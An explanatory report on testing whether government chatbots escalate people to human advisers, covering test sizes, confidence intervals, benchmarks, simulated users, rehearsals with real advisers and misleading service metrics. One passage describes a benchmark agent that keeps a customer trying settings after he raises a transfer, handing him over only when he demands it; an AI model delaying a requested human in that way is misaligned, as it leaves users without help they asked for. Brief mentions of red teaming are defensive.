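### How many cases are enough?

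A chatbot that misses nothing in 300 cases may still miss some people later. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent cases is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the true miss rate could still be about 1%. In the invented service, where 60 conversations a day need a person, that would mean about three missed people in a five-day week. When a test finds no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the true miss rate. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 cases without a miss. If the 40 danger cases had produced no misses, the true miss rate for danger could still have been about 7%.

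When the chatbot does miss some cases, the team needs a range around its recall. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one, where p is the measured recall, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

A result of 285 out of 300 is 95%, with an interval of about 92% to 97%. For the danger cases, 36 out of 40 is 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%. That interval is too wide to be reassuring, and even a rate at the top of it would not be.

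These calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of those the chatbot will receive. Cases that specialists wrote to be difficult are not a random sample, so results on them are better used to find weaknesses than to predict performance after launch.

Precision changes even more with the mix of cases. On a test set with 300 cases of each kind, the invented service's triggers would escalate 285 of those that need a person and about 19 of the others, so precision would be 94%, compared with 32% in a normal day's traffic. A department that planned its staffing from the 94% figure would have far too few advisers.

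A language model can also give different responses to the same message. If it escalates a case correctly 90% of the time, a team that tests the case once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. With three runs, the chance is still 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The team would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

That is practical for the most serious cases. Running each of the 40 danger cases 29 times makes 1,160 runs. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. At that speed, single-message runs would take about three and a half hours one after another. But the extra runs still cover only 40 different cases, so they don't test situations that nobody thought to include.

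### How GDS tested GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat's question router, the part of the system closest to an escalation decision. According to DSIT's public record, the team measured precision and recall on its labelled sample questions. It hasn't published the scores or the test cases.

GDS used a language model to judge the answers. The model compared each answer with an ideal one or with the official pages, and scored qualities such as relevance and "factual recall", roughly how many of the necessary facts the answer contained. This differs from recall in escalation. Content designers and subject specialists from GDS and other departments also assessed answers. In the website pilot, GDS scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, and in the later app pilot it reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions.

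The team also used red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Colleagues from across government did this in the early phases, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The Incubator for AI and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, joined later. The institute's assessment and a separate IT health check both found the chatbot resilient, though neither could guarantee that every attack would fail.

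Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics in the figure GDS published in March 2026. GDS credits both its data scientists and better underlying models, but the published figures don't separate their effects. The standard is fairly strict because an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Accuracy may be lower on particular subjects. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports that the charity's own tests, which used much smaller samples, suggested lower accuracy on tax.

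However, a high accuracy score is very little evidence that a chatbot escalates when it should. A reply that gives the Carer's Allowance claimant the one-month rule can meet every standard for published content and still not give her the date she needs. In the invented service, a chatbot that failed all 60 conversations that need a person could still score 97% if it answered everything else correctly, and 100% if the assessors accepted general answers to personal questions.

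The Government Digital Service (GDS) developed GOV.UK Chat against six criteria, including factual completeness and the handling of out-of-scope questions. None of them covers whether people who need an adviser reach one, which is understandable because the tool can't yet transfer anyone. Before any department connects its advisers to the tool, GDS could still label which of its stored questions needed an adviser and test whether the router would have identified them.

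### Benchmarks of the decision to transfer

Most published tests of escalation come from commercial customer service. *SCOPE* includes one of the clearest, although it tests models that check an agent's work, not the agents themselves. Its 286 test dialogues fall into four groups of about 70, according to whether the user needed a transfer and whether the agent made one, so a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. A transfer counts as necessary when the user has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times.

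Judging these dialogues was harder than the rule makes it seem. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%. The small GPT-5.4-nano, without reasoning, was right 56% of the time, compared with the 51% it would have scored by calling every dialogue correct. Its accuracy rose to 82% when it instead answered two carefully worded questions (whether the user needed a transfer and whether the last reply made one) and ordinary code compared the answers. A team that uses a model to check its chatbot's escalations should probably split the task the same way.

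Atreya and colleagues tested an agent directly and report precision and recall above 90% in all the main handover scenarios at NatWest, including signs of vulnerability and customers who wanted to end the chat. These results are encouraging, but they come from a prepared set of trigger phrases, and the researchers don't give the number of cases. Customers who use words nobody anticipated would be a harder test. Some of the "handoffs" are signposting, because they direct the customer to a specialist phone line. If the invented service had a recall of exactly 90%, it would miss six of its 60 people every day.

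The bank's larger test used about 3,000 simulated customers based on phone transcripts, but it measured whether the agent sorted cases into the right type. A model that rated the simulated conversations and real ones agreed with experts 79 to 92% of the time on criteria such as compliance and factual accuracy. Agreement fell to about 60% on empathy and frustration, so people should check those ratings, particularly if frustration triggers escalation.

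*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the same tasks with different simulated users. In customer service, scores for completing the task under company policy ranged from 23% for MiniMax M3 to 94% for Gemini 3.8. The score combines case outcomes with the use of software tools, so it doesn't measure escalation. The design would suit an escalation test well, because a department could keep a simulated claimant's refusal letter and deadline the same while changing how much information she volunteers and how much she trusts the chatbot.

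What a chatbot writes can also differ from what happens to the user. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live trial with 2,674 users, about half of whom got a new version of an assistant. In the new version, the share of replies that routed people to a human at their request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, and the share that offered a human fell from 9.6% to 2.5%. The actual transfer rate fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%. The paper presents this as evidence that the new version wasn't escalating too little. That is plausible, but different kinds of users could be getting through even at a similar rate, so the team would need to read some of the conversations.

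### What can simulated users miss?

A team can run thousands of conversations overnight with simulated users, but the results partly depend on the simulator. Seshadri's team worked with τ-bench, a widely used test in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. When they changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to real people. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on the hardest tasks, compared with never in simulation, and 39% of the time on moderately difficult ones, compared with 60% in simulation. Part of this gap is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and a task that failed five times may succeed on the sixth. But the simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite than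 the real ones. A chatbot tested only on polite customers may be unprepared for a claimant who types "you people are useless, it's due tomorrow".

*UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that even a simulator that follows its instructions can underrepresent dialects, accessibility needs and hostile behaviour. An agency should have people from those groups use the chatbot before launch, because telling a simulator "you are deaf" is a poor substitute.

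Simulators can also fail at the moment of transfer. In all eight simulator errors identified in the telecom part of *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent had made the transfer. A test could then record a missed escalation that the simulator caused. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, prevents this by instructing the simulated caller to wait until the transfer is under way. The caller then hangs up without speaking to anyone, so the test can't show whether a person answers.

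A commercial benchmark's escalation rules may also be wrong for a public service. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer whose picture messages don't work brings up a transfer to a human, but the agent makes him try several more settings. It transfers him only after those fail and he demands it. A phone company might prefer this because it saves staff time. A benefits service that promises users a human on request should count the delay as a failure, so it needs to relabel borrowed test cases under its own rules.

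### Testing again after a change

A team should rerun the whole set whenever it changes the model or the instructions, even if the change has nothing to do with escalation. In *Act or Escalate?*, escalation thresholds varied between the GPT-5 models and also within the Qwen family, from 56% for Qwen3.5-9B to 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. In the customer service part of Deng and colleagues' *PersonaChatBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% and the later GPT-6 Sol scored 82%.

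Comparing the old and new versions case by case is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose an update lowers the invented chatbot's score from 285 to 275 out of 300, fixing two old misses and introducing 12 new ones. The Wilson intervals for the two totals, 92 to 97% and 88 to 94%, overlap, so the totals alone might not distinguish the drop from noise. The case-by-case comparison gives stronger evidence. If the versions were equally good, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new miss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The team should treat the drop as real and read the 12 conversations. It should also decide each case's result from several runs, to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the update.

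An update that raises the overall score can still be unacceptable if it causes the chatbot to miss a person in danger. The Government Digital Service aimed for each new version of GOV.UK Chat to improve at least one of its six criteria without harming the others. Adding escalation recall for serious cases as a seventh criterion would help protect claimants from such updates. NatWest's researchers replayed their original attacks after fixing the weaknesses, and a benefits team should likewise retest every missed escalation after fixing it.

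The team also needs to check the judge. *SCOPE* reports that GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once for 37% of the examples when run five times on a different task, matching a user's message to items on a screen. If the team replaces the judge and the chatbot at the same time, it can't tell which one changed the scores. Before switching judges, it should run the new one on old conversations that people have labelled.

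Content changes are easier to overlook because they may happen without the chatbot team doing anything. According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat's search index receives each page when a department publishes or updates it. Notre Dame advises running the questions again after content changes, which would be a lot of work if specialists had to mark every answer by hand. A large service could instead link each test case to the pages it depends on. If the DWP changed its guidance on written statements of reasons, the software would rerun the cases linked to that page, and a benefits specialist would check whether the labels were still right.

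## How is the whole route tested, from the chat to a resolved case?

A chatbot that recognises the Carer's Allowance claimant's deadline hasn't yet got her any help. She can still give up in the queue, fail the identity check or reach an adviser who can't register her request. In the invented benefits service, the chatbot escalates 95% of the 60 people who need an adviser each day. Suppose that 90% of those people connect with an adviser, and that the adviser resolves the problem for 90% of those who connect:

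60 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 46

About 14 people a day go without help, although each rate looks respectable. The chatbot fails to escalate three of them, about six are escalated but never reach an adviser, and about five reach an adviser who doesn't solve the problem. Perfect triggers would help only two or three more people a day, while connecting everyone the chatbot escalates would help five more.

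Multiplying the rates works only if each rate is based on people who needed an adviser and got through the previous step. A desk's figures usually cover everybody in the queue, including the 123 people whose questions the chatbot could have answered. If 90% of all 180 connect, advisers talk to 162 people, and a 90% resolution rate means 146 solved problems. But about 111 of the 162 had easy questions. If the advisers solved all of those, they solved only 35 of the 51 harder cases, so the service helped 35 of the original 60 people. The calculation also leaves out anyone who abandons the chat and gets help by phone.

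### Rehearsing with real advisers

To get rates for the right people, a team has to follow individual cases from the first message to the final record. In a rehearsal, testers play the users, real advisers receive the cases, and observers write down what happens. The team can base the rehearsal on its own written specification.

1. A benefits specialist writes each tester a fact sheet. It contains the refusal letter, the date she asked for the statement of reasons, and anything she would mention only if asked. It doesn't tell her what to type. The specialist also writes down the right outcome in advance.
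2. The team creates a file for each invented claimant in a test copy of the case system, so that the adviser has something to open.
3. Testers start chats on their own phones throughout the day. About two in three bring questions that the chatbot tends to escalate unnecessarily, because the desk will have to serve those people too.
4. Advisers work a normal shift. They know that a rehearsal is under way but haven't seen the fact sheets.
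5. One observer sits with the tester and another with the adviser. They record the waiting time, every fact the tester has to repeat, the answer she gets and how the chat ends.
6. The next day, somebody checks the case system for the request and its date, and the tester checks whether she has received written confirmation.

The limits in the table come from the invented service. Another service would set its own, preferably before the rehearsal.

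| Step | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The chatbot offers a person by the message the specialist marked | It gives only the general rule, or keeps asking the tester to rephrase |
| Message to the user | The tester can tell the observer what will happen next and how long it should take | She closes the chat because she thinks she has finished |
| Queue | Nine in ten testers reach an adviser within five minutes | More than one in ten wait longer, or anyone loses her place |
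| Pick-up | The adviser reads the transcript and asks again only for identity details | The tester has to explain her deadline a second time |
| Identity | The adviser opens the right file | The adviser opens another person's file, or ends the chat after a failed check |
| Answer | It matches the specialist's outcome, and the adviser registers the request | It is wrong or incomplete, or consists of a phone number |
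| Closure | The tester has confirmation with the correct date | The software closes the case when somebody leaves the chat |
| Record | The log matches the observers' notes | The times, reason or outcome differ |

The last row is easy to neglect, but the service will depend on its logs once the observers have gone. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the chat service that the US tax agency, the IRS, runs for people who owe tax. The service's reports showed one member of staff handling 603 chats at once, though the system allowed only three. A likely cause was that staff didn't close finished chats, which the software then left open for up to four hours. An observer timing the chats would probably have noticed the error on the first morning.

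A single rehearsal gives only a rough success rate. If 46 of 60 testers who needed a person got the right outcome, the Wilson interval would run from about 65% to 86%. That is precise enough to show that the path has a problem, and the observers' notes should show where.

### Has any government published such a test?

No government appears to have published a pre-launch test that followed users from a chatbot to a resolved case. The closest published work is mostly audits of tax agencies whose services were already public.

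The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes something close to a rehearsal, but by phone. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to test how quickly and accurately agents answered general tax and benefits questions. Seventeen went to a priority line for the northern territories. The other 150 lasted 50 minutes on average. The auditors spent almost 33 of those minutes waiting for an agent and 17 with one, including nearly five on hold.

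On benefits, 56% of the answers were accurate and 33% were complete, and on individual taxes both figures were 17%. The agency's own quality checks had reported rates above 87%. The gap may be partly because its evaluators were too generous. They marked one call as accurate after assessing a single answer, though the agent's other answers were wrong.

But the auditors also reviewed 153 recordings of real calls, in which agents did much better. When callers asked about their own benefits accounts, 98% of the answers were accurate and 90% were complete. Many real callers wanted help with the agency's online portal, and giving that help may be easier than explaining tax rules. A rehearsal's score therefore depends heavily on the questions, so a team should base the needs its testers act out on real cases.

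The auditors tested the agency's chatbot, Charlie, separately. It answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, and nobody followed a user from Charlie to an agent. The general questions asked by phone also couldn't show whether an agent would resolve a case.

TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) used only call recordings. The auditors randomly sampled 200 of nearly 3.8 million IRS calls and found that 52, or 26%, did not meet the agency's standards. In nine instances, the agent promised a transfer but the call ended without one. In 13 others, the line dropped or the agent disconnected before resolving the problem. This method is cheap and uses real callers, but the recordings end with the call, so the auditors couldn't tell whether those people got help later.

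In *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), the UK's Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) describes an experiment of a kind that any agency could run before launch. BIT randomly gave about 5,000 people either a government web page alone or the page with one of four chatbot designs, then asked them six questions about a rent increase and a health problem. People with access to a chatbot scored lower overall than people without one. Those who chose to message it scored higher, though they may have been more careful readers. The experiment had no handover, but it measured what people understood. An escalation test should do the same, because an adviser can state a deadline correctly and still leave the claimant believing that she can wait.

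### Making the route fail on purpose

A rehearsal on an ordinary day will miss the failures that happen on bad ones. The team therefore needs to cause some faults itself.

| Fault | How to create it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Closed desk | Testers ask for a person at 5:41pm on Friday and on a public holiday | The chatbot gives the opening hours and the form, and puts nobody in a queue |
| Surge | Testers bring 36 cases to the desk in an hour | Three reserve advisers join, urgent cases stay at the front, and the queue clears |
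| Lost transcript | A technician blocks the transcript during the transfer | The adviser sees a warning and asks for the facts once |
| Wrong department | The software sends a benefits case to the housing desk | The housing adviser passes on the transcript and stays until a benefits adviser replies |
| Failed login | A tester has no working password | The adviser offers another identity check, and the tester keeps her place |
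| Chatbot outage | A technician turns off the language model | The page still offers a person, the form and a phone number |
| Urgent case at night | A tester sends the form at 9pm with a deadline of midnight | She gets a receipt at once, and the case system later shows the date she sent it |
| Adviser without authority | A manager removes the adviser's permission to register requests | The adviser brings in a named colleague who can do it that day |

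Roughly a dozen testers can run the surge test if each starts a new case after finishing the last. At 36 arrivals an hour, only about six people are waiting by the end of the first hour. Once the three reserves have joined, the desk can finish 48 chats an hour, so a queue of six should clear in about half an hour. If it doesn't, the chats are probably taking longer than the planned ten minutes.

It makes sense to run the outage and surge tests together, because users who lose the chatbot will go to the desk. The team should also turn off the model while people are in the queue, to check that they keep their places.

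Login problems can take up much of an adviser's time. In March 2025, the IRS began testing a link that staff could send during a chat so that taxpayers could prove their identity. TIGTA reports that managers worried staff might wait 15 to 20 minutes while someone created an online account. At the invented desk, that wait would more than double the length of the chat. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) tells webchat users to phone if they fail the identity check twice. This protects people's data, but a tester should make that call to check whether users have to start again.

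The identity test should also include two claimants with similar names. TIGTA read transcripts from 40 IRS chat staff and found that 24 had handled several chats at once. Twelve of the 24 had at least one chat open with a taxpayer whose identity they had verified, which made it easier to send private information to the wrong person.

The test of authority recreates the problem that Code for America met in New York's live chat pilot. During the rehearsal, advisers may be tempted to get a case through by phoning someone they know in another team. The observer should record this as a failure, because that person won't always be available.

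The night test has to continue until somebody processes the form the next morning. A receipt is of little use if the case system dates the request to the next day. At 3am, another tester should send the message about not seeing the point of going on. Emergency contacts should appear immediately, and the tester should stop there without calling them.

### Who should try the route?

Staff who know where to find the button for human help will find the route easier than most of the public, so the team should recruit disabled people, people with limited English and people who rarely use digital services. Each participant should try to complete the whole journey using an invented claimant's papers. The observer shouldn't help, and should record it as a result if a participant gets stuck.

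The team should test each change of channel with the equipment disabled people actually use. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that, according to the app's accessibility statement of March 2026, people using an external keyboard with the Android version of GOV.UK Chat couldn't select individual links in the chatbot's answers. If a link in an answer is the only way to reach a person, those users can't reach one. A deaf participant needs to get from the chat to a resolved case without a phone call, even if the connection drops. Data in Government's official *DVLA webchat service assessment* noted that the webchat team had worked with the Deaf Association and asked the team to keep observing people with different needs.

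Participants with limited English should start in their own language and stay with the case until they can explain what the adviser has done. The observer records how long it takes to find an interpreter and whether the deadline is translated correctly. The team should also compare the language versions of the chatbot. TIGTA found that the IRS chatbot let people type a question in English but offered only a menu in Spanish.

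People with little digital experience are likely to struggle with the identity check. In one recording that the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reviewed, a 90-year-old caller was still trying to find the right answers after nine minutes. Verification took an average of five minutes with personal questions and two with a code sent to the caller's phone. But a code doesn't help someone whose number on file is out of date, so the team needs to test both methods.

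An Australian government example, *Scenario 4*, describes an agency that builds a chatbot to route people to services without consulting the public or frontline staff. The agency pilots the chatbot before launch, but only after building it, and finds that the chatbot can't understand some accents and is hard to use for people with low digital literacy.

These tests can use a small number of participants as long as nobody treats the results as percentages. With five participants from a user group, the team has an 87% chance of seeing a problem that affects one in three people in that group, but only a 41% chance of seeing one that affects one in ten. Five successes therefore don't prove that the route is accessible, but one participant who can't reach an adviser is enough to show a barrier that needs fixing.

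### How can the measures mislead?

Once the public arrives, nobody can observe every case, and the team has to rely on measures that can look good for bad reasons.

The containment rate rises when a service makes its staff harder to reach. In 2024–25, the Canada Revenue Agency redirected about 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering an agent. Each of those calls would count as a success in a containment rate unless the caller reached an agent some other way. If the team publishes the rate, it should also publish an estimate of how many of the people counted as successes got what they needed.

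Abandoned chats can be an early warning, although some people leave a queue because they have found the answer themselves. Abandoned IRS chats rose from 33,781 in the last eleven months of 2023 to 103,057 in 2024, but the IRS left them out of its analysis of the service's performance. An older IRS phone measure, "level of service", excluded callers who hung up before they joined a queue, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. A team should start counting when a user asks for a person.

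The average time to reach a person depends on which callers are counted and how their waits are measured. *Social Security Wait Time Jumps To An Hour* (McIntyre, 2026) explains that the US Social Security Administration counted callers who immediately requested a callback as having waited zero minutes. In June 2025, its average was 13.3 minutes, while people who stayed on the line waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). A callback may well be better than an hour on hold, but the person is still waiting, so the measured time should include everything until an adviser speaks to them. DVLA aims to bring its average call and chat answer time below ten minutes by January 2027, according to Auto Express' *DVLA admits not meeting expectations and turns to AI for help*. An average can hide some very long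 waits, so the time within which nine in ten people reach an adviser is more useful.

Tracking repeat contact reveals some failures that aren't apparent in the first conversation, provided the team can link chats, calls and forms. A count of repeat chats alone will miss a user who leaves the chat and rings the department. The repeat contact rate also includes people who return with a new question and excludes those who have given up, so it could fall because the service is too unhelpful for people to return.

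The share of chats counted as resolved depends a lot on who records the outcome. IRS staff used a code called "resolved or deflected", which included taxpayers they had referred to another part of the agency. TIGTA counted 635,684 recorded outcomes for 2023 and 2024, of which 46% had this code. The remaining 54% were people who had abandoned the chat, lost the connection or been told to phone. Leaving out the abandoned chats would have raised the resolved share to 58%. The exact numbers are doubtful, because staff sometimes chose two codes or none, and the reports contained 22,628 more codes than chats. It is safer to check that the case system contains the claimant's request with the right date, because this doesn't depend on an adviser's opinion of the chat.

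A survey at the end of a conversation reaches only people who are still there. In the invented service, a survey of the 51 people who reached an adviser could show 90% success, although only 77% of the 60 who needed an adviser got help. A Social Security survey had the same gap. Fox News reports that 87% of callers who responded said their problem was resolved at first contact, but the survey covered only people who had reached an employee.

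In *MSP #3*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, sensibly proposes that callers agree to a survey and leave contact details at the start of the call, so they can respond even if the line drops. The office suggested this after the IRS said it couldn't reliably determine why calls were disconnecting.

Someone also has to read users' feedback. The IRS chatbot that TIGTA audited asked users whether it had helped, but officials admitted that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The IRS must have gathered feedback on chatbots separately, since MeriTalk reports that 80% of taxpayers in IRS surveys found them unhelpful.

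Users can be wrong even when they answer honestly. In BIT's experiment, people with access to a chatbot found the tasks easier than people without one did, but scored lower. The claimant might report that the chat was quick and helpful, then discover a week later that she had missed her deadline. A team should therefore check what users report against their case files.

### What do DVLA's webchat figures count?

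DVLA has published counts of its webchat conversations, but these reveal little about whether people solved their problems. The transport minister Lightwood (2026), in *Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency*, told Parliament that the agency's contact centre answered 964,576 contacts by webchat in 2025–26. The chatbot answered 498,780 of these, or 52%, "without any human intervention". Asked how effective the webchat was, he also reported that handling an enquiry took about 90 seconds less by webchat than by phone, but he gave no figure for how many people had solved their problem.

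The 52% shows that the chatbot handles a lot of traffic without using an adviser's time. It doesn't separate people who got the answer they needed from people who gave up. DVLA's public record describes customers leaving the chat once they have an answer, but customers who lose patience leave the same way. The published count could have been the same even if 100,000 of the 498,780 had left confused.

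Some users also had no adviser to choose. DVLA's webchat page lists advisers as available from 8am to 7pm on weekdays and from 8am to 2pm on Saturdays, which leaves 107 of the week's 168 hours when only the chatbot is available. Someone who needs an adviser at 8pm will have a conversation without human intervention, however badly it goes, and may ring the next morning. DVLA would then have two contacts for one problem and might count both as answered.

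The agency's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its December 2025 record gives about 300,000 chatbot users a month and automatic answers for around 20% of webchat enquiries. The minister's total equals about 80,000 webchat contacts a month, with more than half answered automatically. The record may count everyone who opens the chatbot, while the minister counted only contacts that ended in an answer, or the two may cover different periods. Until DVLA publishes its definitions, outsiders can't use the 52% to estimate how many people the chatbot helps.

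The chatbot may still work well. It gives prewritten answers, passes users to an adviser when it can't interpret a question, and lets them ask for an adviser any time during opening hours. Many of the questions it gets are probably simple enough that most people leave satisfied.

DVLA is also well placed to find out whether chats that end without an adviser resolve the user's problem. Some people open the chat because something has gone wrong while they were taxing a vehicle online. Where the chatbot has collected a registration number, an analyst could take a sample of the chats that ended without an adviser and check whether each vehicle had tax a day later. The agency keeps transcripts for 90 days, which leaves enough time, though its data protection team would have to approve the use. General questions may not involve a transaction to check, so DVLA would have to contact a sample of users,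 including those who left mid-chat, and ask whether they got what they came for.

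## Why might a pilot keep its users internal?

An internal pilot, in which the users are public servants or advisers, lets the team look for faults before anyone's payment depends on the answers. A new benefits assistant has no past chats to learn from, whereas DVLA has hundreds of thousands. If a Carer's Allowance claimant is the first person to find a fault, they could miss the deadline for challenging a decision.

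An agency can abandon a tool much more easily if the public has never seen it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, advises governments to start small, with a pilot in one city department that only internal staff can use, according to Government Technology's *AI Smart Assistant Gets to Work in City Development Services*. He co-wrote the National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025), a guide for American officials that discusses pilot testing before full deployment but makes no formal recommendations. Frueh's *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025) reports that another co-author, Nathan McNeese, told a webinar that agencies should try AI in one part of the organisation, ask employees about it, and then "adopt, refine, or abandon" it.

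Digital Government Hub's *AI x Talent Report* (2025) suggests that American states begin with internal uses and let some employees test a tool before the rest get it. It gives the example of Pennsylvania, which tried ChatGPT with 175 employees and collected their feedback.

Much of this advice is about tools that staff will keep using, so an internal pilot tests them on their real users. An internal pilot of a public chatbot is a weaker test, because staff know more than the public and have less at stake, but there are still good reasons to run one.

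### What does a team gain by starting with staff?

An experienced adviser can recognise some wrong answers that a claimant would have no reason to doubt. If the adviser asks the invented benefits assistant about a late statement of reasons and gets only the one-month rule, she will probably notice that the 14 days are missing, because she has dealt with such cases before.

If the adviser misses an error at first, she may still correct it when she opens the file, before it reaches a claimant. According to Government Technology, city staff in Bellevue, Washington, use an AI assistant that looks up the zoning rules for a plot of land and drafts replies to residents' questions, with citations to the development code. Staff check and edit the drafts. Bellevue plans to open the tool to the public later, and residents will then have to check its answers themselves.

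A fault in the escalation route also does less harm when the users are staff. If the transcript disappears during a handover, a staff member can report it and carry on working, but a claimant with a deadline the next day may never get back to an adviser.

Personal data is easier to control in an internal pilot because the agency knows who the users are, can train them, and can give them invented cases to type in. But it can't assume they will always be careful. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) lists typical thoughts of a hurried member of staff, including that she hasn't considered whether the information she is entering is confidential. An adviser with a client on the phone could easily paste in a whole case note.

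The people who will run the advice desk also benefit from trying the chatbot, because they learn what it tends to leave out and can tell the team which facts they want at the top of a transferred chat. The pilot can also reveal gaps in the advisers' own knowledge. SCVO reports that the team behind Caddy, the assistant for Citizens Advice advisers, looks for such gaps by tracking the questions advisers ask and the subjects covered. At a benefits desk, repeated questions about written statements would suggest that advisers need training on them before the public launch.

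### How GOV.UK Chat moved from staff to outside users

The Government Digital Service (GDS) kept the first three of GOV.UK Chat's five early test phases internal. Each phase lasted a couple of weeks. Experts judged the answers and the pages the search found, which helped the team choose the components that worked best together. The team also added safeguards against the attacks that succeeded in red teaming. GDS then tried the chatbot with a dozen users in the fourth phase and invited 1,000 to a live private pilot in the fifth.

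It isn't entirely clear who those 1,000 people were. UKAuthority reported that they worked in central government, which would mean the pilot was still internal. GDS says only that it invited them, but it describes the first three phases as a way to develop the system before showing it to "real users", so the pilot probably included members of the public.

In a survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who checked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of the level GOV.UK needs. In a few cases the chatbot hallucinated, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Staff who know the name of the benefit and the form probably ask fewer ambiguous questions, so an internal pilot could easily have missed this weakness.

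Two other findings matter more for escalation. The team concluded that it needed different ways to redirect people when GOV.UK had no answer. It also found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of a wrong answer because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The pilot used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so its accuracy can't be used to judge today's chatbot. Misplaced trust may have become more of a problem since, because users of a better chatbot see fewer obvious mistakes that would make them cautious. GDS later ran public pilots and opened the tool to app users, without publicity, seven weeks before Hargrove announced the launch.

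### A trial at the Department for Education

At the Department for Education (DfE), a central team of specialists spends a lot of time answering policy questions from regional officers. The digital agency dxw worked with the department on a three-month trial of an assistant for these specialists, and describes the trial in *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*.

The team spent two weeks choosing which ideas to test, then built a prototype in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making AI assistants. In moderated sessions, officers used it on old queries and commented on its answers. Old queries were a sensible place to start because they usually have an answer to compare with and nobody is waiting for a reply. After improving the assistant, the team asked officers to use it on incoming queries for two weeks and keep a diary.

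The assistant couldn't give nuanced answers to questions that depended on local circumstances, but it saved specialists from combing through national guidance for the passage they needed. It seemed less useful when the documents covered many parts of a complicated subject, and dxw doesn't expect such a tool to save time on simple questions people can answer from memory. Its users need to be able to recognise inaccurate answers and may have to reword a query before the assistant can handle it. A department can reasonably expect this of its specialists, but not of claimants using a public service.

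The two groups of officials also needed different kinds of answers. Authoritative replies with links to exact sections suited the specialists but were less useful to the regional officers, generalists who needed answers they could understand quickly. A later version used different voices for different parts of an answer. An answer that satisfies either group may still not suit someone who has just received a refusal letter.

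dxw gives no number of participants, no accuracy rate and no figure for the time saved, and a supplier has some interest in describing its own project favourably. Its account helps to show which questions suit an assistant, but nobody could use it to estimate how often a chatbot would be wrong.

### How did Caddy's supervisors check its answers?

Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a hard case would message a supervisor and wait for guidance. With Caddy, the supervisor starts from a draft. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes a review screen with a box for edits and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Once the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it with any context the supervisor has added.

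Caddy's first users were at two centres in Greater Manchester, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*. Citizens Advice later ran a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, and also took part in a randomised trial comparing advisers who had Caddy with a control group. The government's summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of responses were good enough to go to advisers without revision, and that generating, checking and returning a message took about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

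If each call produced one draft, about 200 drafts weren't good enough to pass on unchanged, which is a strong argument for putting a person between the software and the client. The other results are harder to interpret. Advisers reported their own confidence and success, but they can be confident in a wrong answer. Supervisors can also approve mistakes, yet Stanford Law School treats the 80% approval rate as a measure of accuracy. None of these accounts mentions an independent check of the approved answers.

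Waiting for approval also slowed advisers down. Some wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began exploring this for experienced advisers. The team also planned a bank of vetted answers that could skip supervisor review, and perhaps a chatbot that would give these answers directly to clients. In March 2025, SCVO reported that supervisors still reviewed every draft. Caddy now supports over 40 offices. *Building better frontline services*, a government page about the project, describes it as sending responses for human checks "when needed". If that means some answers now skip review, the trial can't show how safe that is, because supervisors checked every answer in it.

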